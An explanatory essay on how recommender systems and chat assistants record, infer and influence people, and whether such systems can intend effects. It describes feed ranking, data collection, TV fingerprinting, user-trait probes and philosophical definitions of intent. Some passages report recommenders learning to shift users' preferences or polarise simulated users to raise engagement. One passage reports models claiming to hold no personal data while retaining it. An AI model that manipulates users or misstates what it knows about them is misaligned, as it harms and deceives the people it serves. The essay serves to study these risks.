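# Unintended Influence: Whether AI Systems Watch and Influence People Without Meaning To

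## What the question means and how recommender systems work

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a person sees on a service, such as the posts in a social media feed, the next video in an app, or the products on a shop's front page. It bases these choices on predictions of how that person will respond. A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, writes new replies instead of choosing from existing items, and its developers train it partly on people's reactions to earlier replies. Both kinds of system record what people do and affect what they see next. Many users ask whether AI is already watching and influencing them.

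The question of whether AI systems watch and influence people without meaning to has three parts: what the system records, how that changes what people see, believe or do, and whether anyone or anything intended the change. Answering one part settles little about the others. A service could log every tap without changing anyone's mind. A feed could change what a whole country argues about, even though no engineer intended this and nothing suggests that the software is aware of it. Intention is the most difficult part, and it is hard to discuss without knowing roughly what happens between opening an app and seeing a video.

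### How a feed gets made

Suppose someone opens a video app at one in the morning. The app has millions of videos, and it has to choose a few to fill the screen before the viewer notices a delay.

The system first gathers candidates. Computer scientist Arvind Narayanan explains in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023) that this step narrows all the available items to a few hundred, and that it can be crude because a later step ranks them carefully. X (formerly Twitter) draws its candidates from two sources, according to the documentation it published with its code in January 2026. One supplies recent posts from accounts the user follows. The other searches everyone else's posts. A model converts the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then picks the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. Filters then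 remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account.

Next, a model estimates the chance that this person will like each candidate, reply to it, share it or respond in some other way. X's list had fifteen such responses in January, including blocking the author and reporting the post. By August it had about sixty, according to *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a walk-through of the newer code. The model relies on patterns in past behaviour. If people who clicked the same things as this user also clicked certain other things, those become likely candidates. X's model used only the last 128 posts the user engaged with, according to Social Media Today's January article *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*.

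Nobody programs the ranking algorithm with a theory of what hooks people. Social media companies employ psychologists, but in Narayanan's account their expertise goes into designing the app's buttons and screens and hardly at all into the ranking. The algorithm's predictions are accurate in aggregate, over very large numbers of people, but not very good for any one person. Narayanan put the share of recommended posts that users engage with at under 1% on most platforms and a little over 5% on TikTok.

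The system now has several predictions for each video, which it combines into a single score for sorting. Engineers choose how much weight each prediction gets. The example below uses made-up predictions and weights. A like counts 1, a reply counts 4, and each minute of expected watch time counts 0.5.

| Video | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes watched | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
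| Two streamers quarrelling | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.9 | 0.04 + 0.24 + 0.45 = 0.73 |
| Woodworking clip | 0.10 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.50 = 0.64 |
| Advice on falling asleep | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.4 | 0.12 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.34 |

The quarrel ranks first, although the viewer is less likely to "like" it than either of the other two. If an engineer cuts the weight on replies from 4 to 1, the quarrel's score drops to 0.55 and the woodworking clip, now at 0.61, ranks first instead. The viewer's tastes have not changed, and the engineer may have no opinion about quarrels.

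On 13 August 2026, X published its real weights, which gave a like 0.5, a reply 5, a share by copied link 20 and a report −234 (Antipov, 2026, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*). The weight for a report multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will report the post, not the number of reports already made. X added a note explaining this the next day to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. The predicted chance of a report is on average over a thousand times smaller than that of a like, so it needs a large weight to affect the score at all. These numbers may not last, because platforms tend to change their weights frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* pointed out after an earlier release.

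Sorting by score would give a usable ranking, but engineers usually adjust it with extra rules. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* describes two such rules at X. The first multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and the third by 0.4375, so that one prolific account cannot fill the feed. The second takes a quarter off the score of posts from accounts the user does not follow.

The viewer then watches, skips or replies, and the app logs it. Engineers retrain the model on these logs, and the new model ranks the next night's videos. Narayanan estimates that the logs would cover over half a million videos for someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, if the videos average 20 seconds and the person skips half of them.

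Engagement means the actions recorded in those logs, such as clicks, likes, replies and watch time. Companies have larger goals, such as advertising revenue or users who stay for years, but nobody has a good way to measure how recommending one video at one moment affects those goals. Engagement is recorded immediately for every item, so companies use it as a stand-in when training their systems. Before 2012, YouTube optimised for a poor stand-in, the share of people who clicked, and lurid thumbnails spread across the site until the company switched to expected watch time. Engagement can also differ from what people say they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* found that users did not prefer the political tweets that Twitter's ranking selected for them.

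The log is also flawed because it records responses only to items the system showed, and people pay more attention to items near the top. A model trained on the log therefore learns partly from how the previous model selected and ranked items.

### Designed influence, side effects and learned strategies

When a clip ends in the app at one in the morning, another starts by itself because a product team decided that the next video should play without a tap. The team expected people to watch for longer, and many do. This is designed influence, meaning an effect on users that the people who built or run the system intended. The term doesn't imply wrongdoing, since the same team might design a reminder to go to bed. Narayanan, though, considers the platforms' reliance on quick, automatic reactions entirely deliberate, and the industry calls it "frictionless design".

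Emergent influence is an effect that nobody intended, and it comes about in two quite different ways.

Suppose the viewer clicked on three woodworking clips last week. The model now predicts that she will click on more of them, so the feed offers her more. The log fills up with woodworking, and after some rounds of retraining she sees little else. This narrowing is a side effect, meaning an emergent effect that would occur whether or not it raised the objective (the number the company trains the system to increase). It might lower the objective if she gets bored and closes the app.

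Now suppose the system can recommend either a funny clip that she would probably enjoy and finish, or the first part of a twelve-part series, which she is slightly less likely to finish tonight. Over many nights of training, viewers who started a series came back the next day and clicked again, so the system puts the series first. Putting the series first is a learned strategy, which means behaviour that training selected because its effect on users raises the objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which a recommender steers users into a long series and they keep watching because of the time they have already spent on it.

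A click is both an effect on the user and the thing the system counts, so in a sense a recommender selects every video for its effect on the user. The term is more useful when the system reaches its objective by changing the person in a way that makes later clicks more likely, such as through a new habit, a shifted interest or an unfinished story. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, use "user tampering" for cases where a system learns to shift preferences or opinions in this way, and they produced it with simulated users. Long-horizon optimisation, which is training that counts later rewards as well as the immediate response, gives a system more room to learn to do this. A system with an incentive to do so may still not have learned how, because the data may be too limited or the training too short.

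None of these three definitions requires the system to be conscious. In designed influence, the intention belongs to people. A side effect requires no intention from people or the system. A learned strategy depends on which behaviour training kept and why, and both could be facts about a program with no inner life.

In a fourth case, outsiders intend the influence. At one in the morning, the viewer may also see an advertisement for sleeping pills from a seller who has found out when sleepless people click, and a confession that its creator has cut into twelve parts, each ending just before the interesting bit. The seller and the creator did not build the app, but they use its ranking for their own ends, and the company may dislike the result as much as the viewer does. Narayanan gives the example of advertisers who have learned to show earwax or toenail fungus. Clicks on advertisements are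 so rare that if one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system counts the advertisement as a success, and it does not record everyone else's disgust.

Some of this adaptation is open. Two weeks after X released its weights, *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) explained to musicians and marketers how native video, reply loops and penalties on links affect their promotion. X kept private the components that use its language model Grok to predict whether a post breaks the rules. According to Kumari's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*, the company said this was to stop bad actors from getting around those rules or producing spam. People can also adapt without planning to. Narayanan reads the research as showing that American politicians became less civil online because uncivil posts brought them more attention.

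### One effect, several explanations

Suppose that after a month the viewer's feed is almost all quarrels and she goes to sleep an hour later than she used to. Somebody at the company may have raised the weight on replies, knowing that quarrels keep people in the app. Her own clicks may have narrowed the feed each time the system was retrained on them. Training may have favored a narrower feed because viewers with predictable habits are easier to keep engaged, an incentive that Carroll and colleagues describe for recommenders in general. Creators may have noticed that quarrels spread and begun to stage them. Or she may have come to like quarrels for reasons of her own, and the recommendations followed her taste. She can't tell these explanations apart from what she sees in the app, and several of them can be true together.

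Facebook's feed is an example of such a mixture. In 2018 the company began to rank posts by what it called meaningful social interactions, saying it aimed to show more from friends and family and less from media and brands. Contrary to that aim, posts that provoked outrage gained reach. Narayanan identifies a likely cause in the ranking weights, which counted a reshare thirty times as much as a like. Publishers had also noticed that reactions were valuable, and a former social media producer described deliberately posting divisive material to draw comments. An observer who saw only the angrier feed could not have told how much of the change came from Facebook's weights and how much from the publishers.

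A deliberate campaign by the operator could look like something the system had learned by itself, because the difference lies in the reward, which users never see. Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, trained recommenders on simulated users with rewards that explicitly favoured changing their political beliefs. The thesis was inspired by a recommender that had learned to polarise simulated users when it was rewarded only for engagement.

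Three kinds of evidence can help tell these explanations apart. Company records are the most direct evidence of design, because a memo or a dated change to a weight can show what staff wanted. Published code can include the weights that engineers set, but a learned strategy would be inside the trained model that produces the predictions, and nobody can find it by reading the scoring formula. Measurements of the data that an app sends to its servers can rule out some explanations, since a system cannot adapt to a signal it never receives, but they don't establish the effects on people.

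An audit is a study that records what a deployed system shows, usually from outside the company. It could establish that the viewer's feed holds more quarrels than a chronological feed, which lists posts from the accounts she follows with the newest first. It could not establish why, or how the quarrels affected her. To measure effects on viewers, researchers need an experiment. If they turn autoplay off for a random half of viewers, and the two halves' bedtimes later differ by more than chance would produce, autoplay caused the difference. Such experiments are poor at detecting slow effects. Facebook found that extra notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year, and Narayanan points out that companies can rarely run a test for even six months. Experiments are even worse at detecting collective effects, because if a feed damages public debate, people in the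 control group are exposed to the same debate.

To tell a side effect from a learned strategy, someone has to change what the behaviour achieves and see whether the behaviour changes too. Carroll and colleagues discuss a test along these lines. In a simulation, researchers can do this easily by retraining the recommender so that tomorrow's clicks no longer count. If the feed narrows just as much, the narrowing was a side effect, and if it stops narrowing, a learned strategy becomes the better explanation. Mathematical models and simulations can show in this way that a certain kind of training produces learned strategies, at least with artificial viewers whose reactions the researchers wrote. Running the same test on a deployed app requires access to its training, which people outside the company seldom get. Outsiders can do more with chat assistants, because they can put the same request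 to the same model hundreds of times and vary only what they tell it about the person asking.

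## What deployed systems record and infer about people

When a viewer watches a woodworking clip to the end at one in the morning, her video app logs it. After several such nights, software might infer that she has a new baby and place her in a group of users that a nappy company can pay to reach. An employee might also open her account and read the log. People call all of this "being watched", but the logging and inferring happen constantly, whether or not an employee ever looks.

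### What companies collect

In December 2020 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, ordered nine companies to describe what they did with people's data. They were Amazon, Facebook, YouTube, Twitter, Snap, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok), Discord, Reddit and WhatsApp. The answers covered 2019 and 2020, and FTC staff published their findings in *A Look Behind the Screens* (2024). The staff mostly could not say which company did what, because the law protects trade secrets.

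The services recorded between 5 and 135 measures of each user's behavior, with an average of 28. Most companies counted the messages a user sent or received. At least one logged keystrokes inside its app, which it said helped it detect fraud and security incidents. But most kept no record of changes users made to their privacy settings.

Much of the data came from outside the services. Some companies gave advertisers a "pixel", code that an advertiser adds to its own website to report visitors' actions back to the social media company. Most of the companies that sold advertising also bought data from brokers, such as household income and location. Companies could also hold data on people without an account, if a friend had uploaded a contacts list or a shop had uploaded its customer list.

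Companies that bought data often could not say what they held. When the FTC asked which characteristics they tracked, some offered only broad categories and others sent spreadsheets with thousands of entries. When users asked for their data to be deleted, some services removed the identifying details and kept the rest.

All this information comes from the companies themselves, and it probably leaves things out. The FTC's head of consumer protection complained that many of their answers were incomplete and self-serving. The staff's phrase "vast surveillance", however, comes from a document that argues for new privacy laws. According to the law firm Mintz (2024), every commissioner voted to release it, but two also published dissenting statements.

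The practices are also six years old. In 2021 Apple began to require apps to ask before tracking people across other companies' apps, which cut off some of this data for users who refused. A company may also use only a little of what it stores. X's ranking model used 128 past posts, a tiny part of what a platform could keep about someone over ten years.

### Televisions that recognise what is on the screen

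A smart television can log what it displays without help from the apps. Automatic content recognition (ACR) captures the picture or sound many times a minute and reduces each capture to a short code, called a fingerprint. The set sends the fingerprints to a server, which matches them against a library of known programmes and advertisements. Manufacturers use the matches to sort viewers into audience segments for advertisers. In 2017 the FTC sued the manufacturer Vizio for doing this without viewers' consent.

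Anselmi, Callejo and colleagues (2024), in *Watching TV with the Second-Party*, measured the traffic from Samsung and LG sets in the UK and in California. They routed each set's internet traffic through a server that recorded it, and ran the set for an hour at a time in six situations. The traffic was encrypted, so they measured how much data each set exchanged, and when, with servers that had "acr" in their names. The table gives their UK results in kilobytes, with tracking switched on. The Samsung column covers only the server they believed received the fingerprints.

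| What the set was doing | LG | Samsung |
|---|---|---|
| Showing a broadcast channel from an aerial | 4,760 | 441 |
| Acting as a screen for a laptop or console (HDMI cable) | 4,297 | 205 |
| Mirroring a phone or laptop over Wi-Fi | 266 | 30 |
| Running the Netflix or YouTube app | 264 | 9 |
| Showing the manufacturer's own streaming channels | 263 | 9 |
| Sitting on the home page | 265 | none |

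Even when used only as a monitor for a laptop, the LG set sent almost as much tracking traffic as it did for broadcast television. The Netflix and YouTube apps produced little traffic in either country, perhaps because of copyright or contracts. In the US, the manufacturers' own streaming channels produced about as much as broadcast channels did.

Logging out of the television account made no difference, but both sets stopped contacting these servers once the researchers opted out. To be thorough, the researchers had changed eleven settings on the LG and six on the Samsung, although the "viewing information" setting is the one that turns ACR off.

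Anselmi and colleagues could not look inside the packets, so they inferred that the heavy traffic carried fingerprints based on its volume and regular timing, about every fifteen seconds on the LG and every minute on the Samsung. Their filter would have missed a recognition server whose name didn't reveal its purpose. A software update could have changed any of this since 2024.

### Whether phones listen

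The best-known suspicion about phones is that they record conversations and use them to choose advertisements. *Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) tested this on 17,260 Android apps from four app stores. The researchers checked the apps' code for use of the camera and microphone, then ran apps automatically on ten phones and searched the outgoing traffic for sound, pictures and video. Gizmodo reported that more than 9,000 of the apps had permission to use the camera and microphone, and that over 8,000 sent information to Facebook.

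They found apps that recorded the screen and sent the recording to another company, but none that turned on the microphone unexpectedly or sent out audio unprompted. The screen-recording code came from outside firms' software that developers had built into their apps, and it needed no user permission. Computer scientist David Choffnes, who co-supervised the study, said in Northeastern University's *Is your smartphone spying on you?* (2018) that any app could capture the screen and whatever the user typed. Such a recording could include a password or a credit card number.

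The researchers declined to call this proof that phones don't listen. Their program could not create accounts or sign in, as PhoneArena's *Researchers find no evidence that Android apps eavesdrop* pointed out, so it would have missed an app that listened only to signed-in users. Because the researchers were looking for media files, they would also have missed an app that turned speech into text on the phone and sent only the text. The study covered only Android. In slides from the following year, Pan and colleagues wrote that some major iPhone apps also recorded the screen, and called for more work on iOS.

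Nobody seems to have repeated the 2018 test at the same scale. It is still good evidence against mass recording by ordinary apps at that time, but weaker evidence about phones in 2026, which are much better at transcribing speech.

Voice assistants are a separate case because their microphones have to stay on to detect a spoken command. Google has agreed to pay $68 million to settle a class action claiming that its assistant eavesdropped on users and shared private conversations with advertisers, according to The Hans India's *Privacy Fears Rise as Two in Three Indians Report Ads*. The settlement does not establish whether the claims were true.

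### How many people believe it, and why

Panda Security's *Does Your Phone Listen to You?* found that 48% of 1,000 Americans surveyed in October 2019 believed their phone was listening to them. The company sells security software, so it has a reason to publicise the worry. In a survey by the Indian platform LocalCircles, 67% of respondents had noticed advertisements for things they had only talked about, up from 53% four years earlier. Those respondents did not necessarily believe that a microphone was the cause.

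Academic surveys have found the same experience in countries with quite different privacy laws. *Conversation-Related Advertising and Electronic Eavesdropping* surveyed 300 people in the United States, 293 in the Netherlands and 293 in Poland, and found widespread belief in conversation-related advertising in all three countries. Segijn, Strycharz and colleagues (2025), in *My phone must be listening!*, surveyed 886 people in the same countries. The totals match, so the two papers probably describe the same respondents and shouldn't count as independent confirmation. The 2025 paper raises the possibility that the belief itself changes behaviour, for example by making people speak less freely near their devices, which could happen even if phones never recorded conversations.

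Christo Wilson, one of the researchers who tested the Android apps, called the suspicion "probably a rational fear" in The CyberWire's *Research Saturday 9.15.18* (2018). Phones have microphones that apps can use, and companies collect a lot of data from the devices.

Coincidence probably accounts for some of the cases in which people see an advertisement for something they recently talked about. Suppose a person sees 100 advertisements a day, and one in a thousand happens to match something she talked about that day. She will see a match about every ten days, and she will remember it but forget the 999 advertisements that didn't match.

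Stacker's *Is your phone actually listening to you?* quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which attributes advertisements that fit too well to companies targeting people with huge lists of information collected by means other than listening. The article also quotes a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 67% of respondents said they understood little or nothing about how companies handle their data.

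### Why inference can replace listening

Suppose the viewer tells her sister over lunch that the baby won't sleep, and that evening she sees an advertisement for a sleep-training course, though she has typed nothing about it into her phone. She may have watched three videos about infants last week, or a shop where she bought a cot may have uploaded her email address. Her sister may have searched for a course to recommend after lunch, and some of the ranking models that companies described to the FTC used the activity of a user's friends and family.

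Companies also used software to guess facts that users had not supplied, most often their age. Some inferred education, relationship status, home ownership, household income or the ages of a user's children, and their lists of interests included "newlyweds" and "divorce support". Very few reported collecting or inferring race or ethnicity. Leaving a profile field blank therefore offers limited protection, and at least one company kept using inferred data for advertising after a user had opted out of targeting.

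A company's inferences also depend on what it wants to know. FTC commissioner Bedoya noted that some companies said their software could tell that a user was 13 or 14 but could not detect a user under 13. Children under 13 have stronger legal protection in the US.

Advertisers can profit from guesses that are usually wrong. In an invented example, 3% of an app's users have a new baby, and the app builds a segment of users in which 30% do. A nappy company that advertises to this segment reaches ten times as many new parents as it would by showing the same number of advertisements to users at random, although the guess is wrong for seven in ten people in the segment. Those seven scroll past the advertisement, while the three new parents may wonder how the advertiser could tell they had a baby.

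A person's writing can reveal more about them than a list of their interests. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a simple classifier to guess a chat user's age, gender, education or socioeconomic status by counting short runs of text in the conversation. It was right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the trait. When Garg trained it on conversations with one chat model and tested it on conversations with another, accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%.

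These figures would almost certainly be lower for real people, because whoever wrote the role-played conversations was trying to reveal the trait. Someone asking for help with a spreadsheet gives a classifier much less evidence.

### What language models represent about the person typing

A chat assistant gets its data directly from its conversations with the user. The model processes the conversation so far each time it replies, and some services also carry details into later conversations. People tell assistants about illnesses, debts and divorces that a video app would have to guess at. They also reveal things they never state, such as their age, and researchers have looked for signs that the model infers these.

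The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from a language model's activations, the lists of numbers the model produces as it processes text. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open model from Meta, using synthetic conversations, including 4,000 for age and 4,500 for education. The probes for identifying users' traits were right 94% to 98% of the time.

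It is tempting to conclude that the model builds up a picture of its user. Garg objects that the simple text classifier, which has no access to the model at all, does about as well. If the words already give the answer away, a probe can succeed merely because the activations carry those words. Garg therefore measures how much of the possible improvement over the text a probe achieves:

(probe's score − score from the text alone) ÷ (best possible score − score from the text alone)

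The measure gives a clear result for probes trained to detect whether a statement is true. Researchers trained these probes on statements that compare numbers, then tested them on statements about Spanish translations. The probes scored 0.97, while a text classifier scored 0.49, no better than guessing. The probes' lead of 0.48, divided by the 0.51 between the classifier's score and a perfect 1, is about 0.94, so wording alone can't explain their success. For user traits, the text classifier scores so highly that the probes' scores fall within its margin of error. Garg concludes that the role-played conversations can neither establish nor rule out an internal representation of the user.

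Even a convincing probe would not show whether the model uses the information when it writes a reply. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) comes closer to answering that question by comparing activations with answers. The researchers wrote short introductions from imaginary users and studied what the models inferred about age, gender, race and socioeconomic status. They paired neutral details, such as water, with stereotyped ones, such as beer, which they associated with men.

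When a model's answer named no demographic group, it was usually some version of "I don't have access to personal data unless it has been shared with me". Such a reply is poor evidence that the model has inferred nothing, because two of the models, OLMo and Gemma, sometimes left out the user's age even though the rest of the answer showed that they had retained it. Some inferences were also wrong. OLMo and Llama miscalculated children's birth years, which made the children look like teenagers.

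### Who looks at the record

Most of the companies that answered the FTC used people to check automated decisions only in limited settings. The most common was content moderation, where staff might review a sample of what the software had removed. Only a few mentioned people checking recommendations or search results. These answers cover checks on software, not how often an employee opens a particular person's account. But software can build a feed or an advertising segment without anyone reading the log it is based on.

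Televisions work the same way. A server can match a fingerprint to a football game and add the household to a segment of sports fans without any employee knowing that anyone there likes football. Anselmi and colleagues measured the traffic that would make this possible. They left any effect on the advertisements a household sees to later work. Even if the advertisements do change, the household might buy what it would have bought anyway.

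## Whether a system without awareness can pursue an effect

People naturally say that a video app "wants" viewers to return when it has learned to put a twelve-part series first. Philosophers disagree about whether a machine could literally want something. The question matters in practice because some definitions of manipulation, and some laws, apply only where someone or something intends the effect.

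### The case that pursuit needs no awareness

In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) described three ways to predict what a thing will do. To predict when an alarm clock will ring, someone could study its springs and gears and apply the laws of physics. It is much easier to assume that the clock will work as designed and ring at the time it is set for. This assumption fails if the clock breaks or someone tampers with it.

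A third way to predict a chess computer's moves is to treat it as a rational player, work out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expect it to act accordingly. An opponent might predict that it won't take the knight because it "knows" that it would then lose its rook. Dennett called this the intentional stance.

Dennett held that anything whose behaviour the method predicts reliably and in many cases really does have beliefs, so he saw the method as more than a handy shortcut. Whether its predictions succeed is a matter of fact, and predictions from astrology, for example, fail. *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011) quotes him as holding that some computers are undeniably intentional systems, whether or not any computer can be conscious.

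Evolution gives another reason to think that a system can pursue an effect without awareness. Some orchids have flowers that look and smell like female bees, and males that try to mate with them carry the pollen away. The orchids didn't plan this resemblance, which improved over many generations because plants whose flowers happened to look or smell slightly more like a bee left more offspring. Still, any explanation of the flower's shape has to include its effect on bees.

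Training can work in a similar way. Suppose a company tests ten versions of its ranking model, keeps the version whose users return most often, makes ten slightly altered copies of it and repeats the test. After fifty rounds, the surviving version might favour videos that stop before the ending, because viewers who were shown such videos returned more often. This could happen even though no engineer asked for it and no version contained a prediction about habits or suspense.

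A system has functional intent, a limited kind of intent, if it selects its actions for their results, whether or not it has awareness.

### The case that only people intend anything

The philosopher John Searle accepted that people talk about machines in this way. He would say that his thermostat perceives changes in temperature, or that his carburettor knows when to enrich the mixture. But he considered these descriptions "as-if", meaning that they were useful ways of talking about things that have no beliefs.

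Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean being about something, as a belief can be about the milk in the fridge. A shopping list is also about milk, but only because a person wrote it for that purpose. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech acts and intentionality* describes Searle's view that words have derived intentionality, which rests on the intrinsic intentionality of minds and brains. On this view, a recommender's objective would resemble the shopping list. It would be a number that stands for return visits because engineers decided that it should, and only the people who design and operate the system would intend anything.

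Dennett's test can seem too easy to pass. He reported an electrician's remark that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground, but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The remark helped protect a water pump, yet few people would conclude that lightning has desires. A follower of Dennett can reply that physics predicts the same thing, so the intentional stance adds little. They still have to concede that a successful prediction doesn't show that a system feels anything or deserves blame.

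Searle's side also has to concede that something can be neither intended nor accidental. In the example of the ten versions, the engineers intended more return visits, but they did not intend the missing endings and may not know about them. If only people can intend things, nobody intended the missing endings. But they are not an accident either, because the version that tends to produce them survived because of their effect on return visits.

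Much of the remaining dispute is about words. Followers of Dennett and Searle could agree on which videos the system shows, how training produced that behaviour, and what the system would show if unfinished stories stopped bringing people back, yet still disagree about whether to call it intending. They would also disagree about whether minds have a special kind of intentionality that machines lack, but the terms of that question are unclear too. According to Van Moer, the philosophical literature contains no strict definition of "intrinsic intentionality", and many philosophers confuse it with "original intentionality".

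Whether the behaviour depends on its effect is a factual question that experiments can help to answer. A rock that happens to block a pipe reduces the flow of water, but it would still be there if the pipe were wider. By contrast, the surviving version of the ranking model would have lost to another version if viewers had hated unfinished stories.

### Intending an effect because it is worth having

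Several researchers have tried to turn this difference into a definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, start with a system that has a model of the world, which gives the probable results of each action, and a utility function, which gives the value of each result. The system intended an action if it meets three conditions:

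- It performed the action.
- It could have done something else.
- By its own estimates, no other action had a higher expected value.

Almost any program that picks the highest-scoring option would pass. The definition of intending to affect a particular thing is more demanding. Roughly, a system acts in order to affect something if it would have had no reason to prefer that action when the thing was already settled.

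In the invented figures below, a recommender chooses between a funny clip and the first part of a series, and it values only clicks.

| Choice | Clicks tonight | Clicks on later visits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funny clip | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
| First part of the series | 0.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Funny clip, if the viewer would return as often as after the series | 0.9 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

The system picks the series because 2.3 is more than 1.9. If the viewer would come back equally often either way, the clip would be the better choice, at 2.4. So the system picks the series in order to affect her later visits. The full definition also requires the smallest set of effects that passes this test, which excludes effects that played no part in the choice.

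Suppose the series also makes her go to bed an hour later. If her bedtime were already fixed and her clicks stayed the same, the series would still score higher, 2.3 to 1.9, so the late night is an unintended side effect. But if she clicks more because she stays up, the late night is a means to the clicks, and whether the system intended it can depend on how the researcher has divided up the events.

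Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner find the same problem in a version of the trolley problem. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one man, whose body will stop it. If the model represents hitting the man and killing him as separate events, whoever diverts the trolley intends the first but not the second. If the model combines them into one event, that person intends his death. The definition makes intention precise only after someone has chosen what to put in the model.

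To intend a particular outcome, the system must also regard it as possible and value it at least as highly as any other. A surgeon who performs a dangerous operation intends to affect whether the patient lives, but doesn't intend the patient's death.

### Intent modelled on criminal law

Courts have had to judge intent without access to anyone's utility function. Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, takes the law as a starting point, mainly that of England and the United States. An algorithm directly intends a result if it meets four conditions:

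- **Free agency:** it could have acted differently.
- **Knowledge:** it can observe the result or infer it.
- **Foreseeable causality:** by its own estimate, the action can cause the result.
- **Aim:** it aims at the result, or it could have chosen an action that it estimated was less likely to cause it.

An intended result doesn't have to be likely, and it doesn't have to happen. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends to kill, and so does a person who plants a bomb that turns out to be a dud. Any step necessary to reach an intended result is also intended.

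The second half of the aim condition is very broad, because nearly everything a recommender shows makes some result more likely than another choice would have. Ashton defends this half as reflecting how courts infer people's purposes from their actions, but admits that an autonomous car that always minimised the chance of harm might never leave the garage.

Ashton also includes oblique intent, which covers side effects that are almost certain. In the standard legal example, a man puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but he knows they will die if the bomb explodes. He can be guilty of murder under English law, but he did not intend the deaths under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, because he would have planted the bomb even if the passengers would have survived.

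The same disagreement applies to the viewer's late night. If the recommender's own estimates made an hour of lost sleep almost certain, Ashton's definition would count that loss as obliquely intended, even if it did not increase clicks. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) accepts several of Ashton's requirements and says that Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions fail them. But its own, later definition also excludes side effects, so the disagreement over them is more than a gap in the earlier work.

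### Adapting when the effects change

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) rely more on experiments than on a list of mental attributes. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions influenced the world differently.

Their example is a mouse on ice, with one square to its left and one to its right. It reaches the side it chooses 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the other. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. A mouse that chooses right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and one that chooses left gets it with probability 0.30. If someone moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and the mouse can learn this, it will start choosing left.

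A further test separates the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. Suppose the experimenters make the mouse equally likely to get the cheese wherever it ends up. The mouse then has no reason to adjust to how slippery the ice is, because its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Similar reasoning applies to retraining a recommender so that tomorrow's clicks no longer count.

Unexpectedly, the definition does not count a system that has stopped learning as an agent by itself. If someone replaced a thermostat's heater with a cooler, the thermostat would still switch it on in a cold room and make the room colder, so the thermostat is not an agent. But designers who knew about the change would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say the same about a trained program that no longer learns and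 the training that produced it. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

### A thermostat, a most-popular list and a recommender

The thermostat also fits the other definitions poorly. It does not predict what will happen when it switches the boiler on, so it lacks the foresight that Ashton requires. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition requires a model of the world and a utility function. An observer could supply both, for example by saying that the thermostat "believes" the boiler heats the room and "values" 20 degrees. That description would be useful in Dennett's sense, but the model would exist only in the observer's mind.

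A news site's list of its most popular articles affects people more than a thermostat does. Readers click on the articles at the top, which keeps them there. The list sorts articles only by number of clicks and never compares how readers would respond to different orders. If readers began to avoid whichever article was at the top, that article would drop as others overtook it in clicks, but the sorting rule would stay the same. The list therefore has no functional intent, and the advantage it gives to already popular articles is a side effect. The site's editors may have intended that advantage, or may have dropped other lists that brought in fewer readers, in which case the process that chose the list was sensitive to its effects.

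A recommender trained on long-term use comes much closer. It estimates how many clicks will follow each choice over days or weeks and picks the choice with the highest estimate. If those estimates count as its utility function, it can satisfy Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition in the way the table shows. It also meets most of Ashton's conditions, since it has alternatives and can observe whether people return.

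It is doubtful whether such systems meet the foresight condition. Many are "model-free", meaning they learn how much reward a choice tends to bring without learning why. A model-free recommender might store the total of 2.3 for the series but no separate prediction about later visits, and nothing about habits or sleep. Ashton argues that these systems still plan implicitly, because the expected reward carries information about later events. That seems enough to say that the system pursues return visits, but it is much weaker support for saying that the system foresaw a particular change in the viewer.

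Under Kenton and colleagues' definition, the recommender running tonight would probably not be an agent, because it would keep showing the series even if people stopped coming back for it. It would switch to something else after retraining on new logs. A company that continually retrains its model therefore operates something that counts as an agent, but this agent includes the training process and the company's engineers who are part of it.

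### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

A system can pursue an effect on people without manipulating them. A program that orders maths exercises so that students learn faster pursues a change in what they know, which is its purpose. Carroll and colleagues, who give this example, sort definitions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

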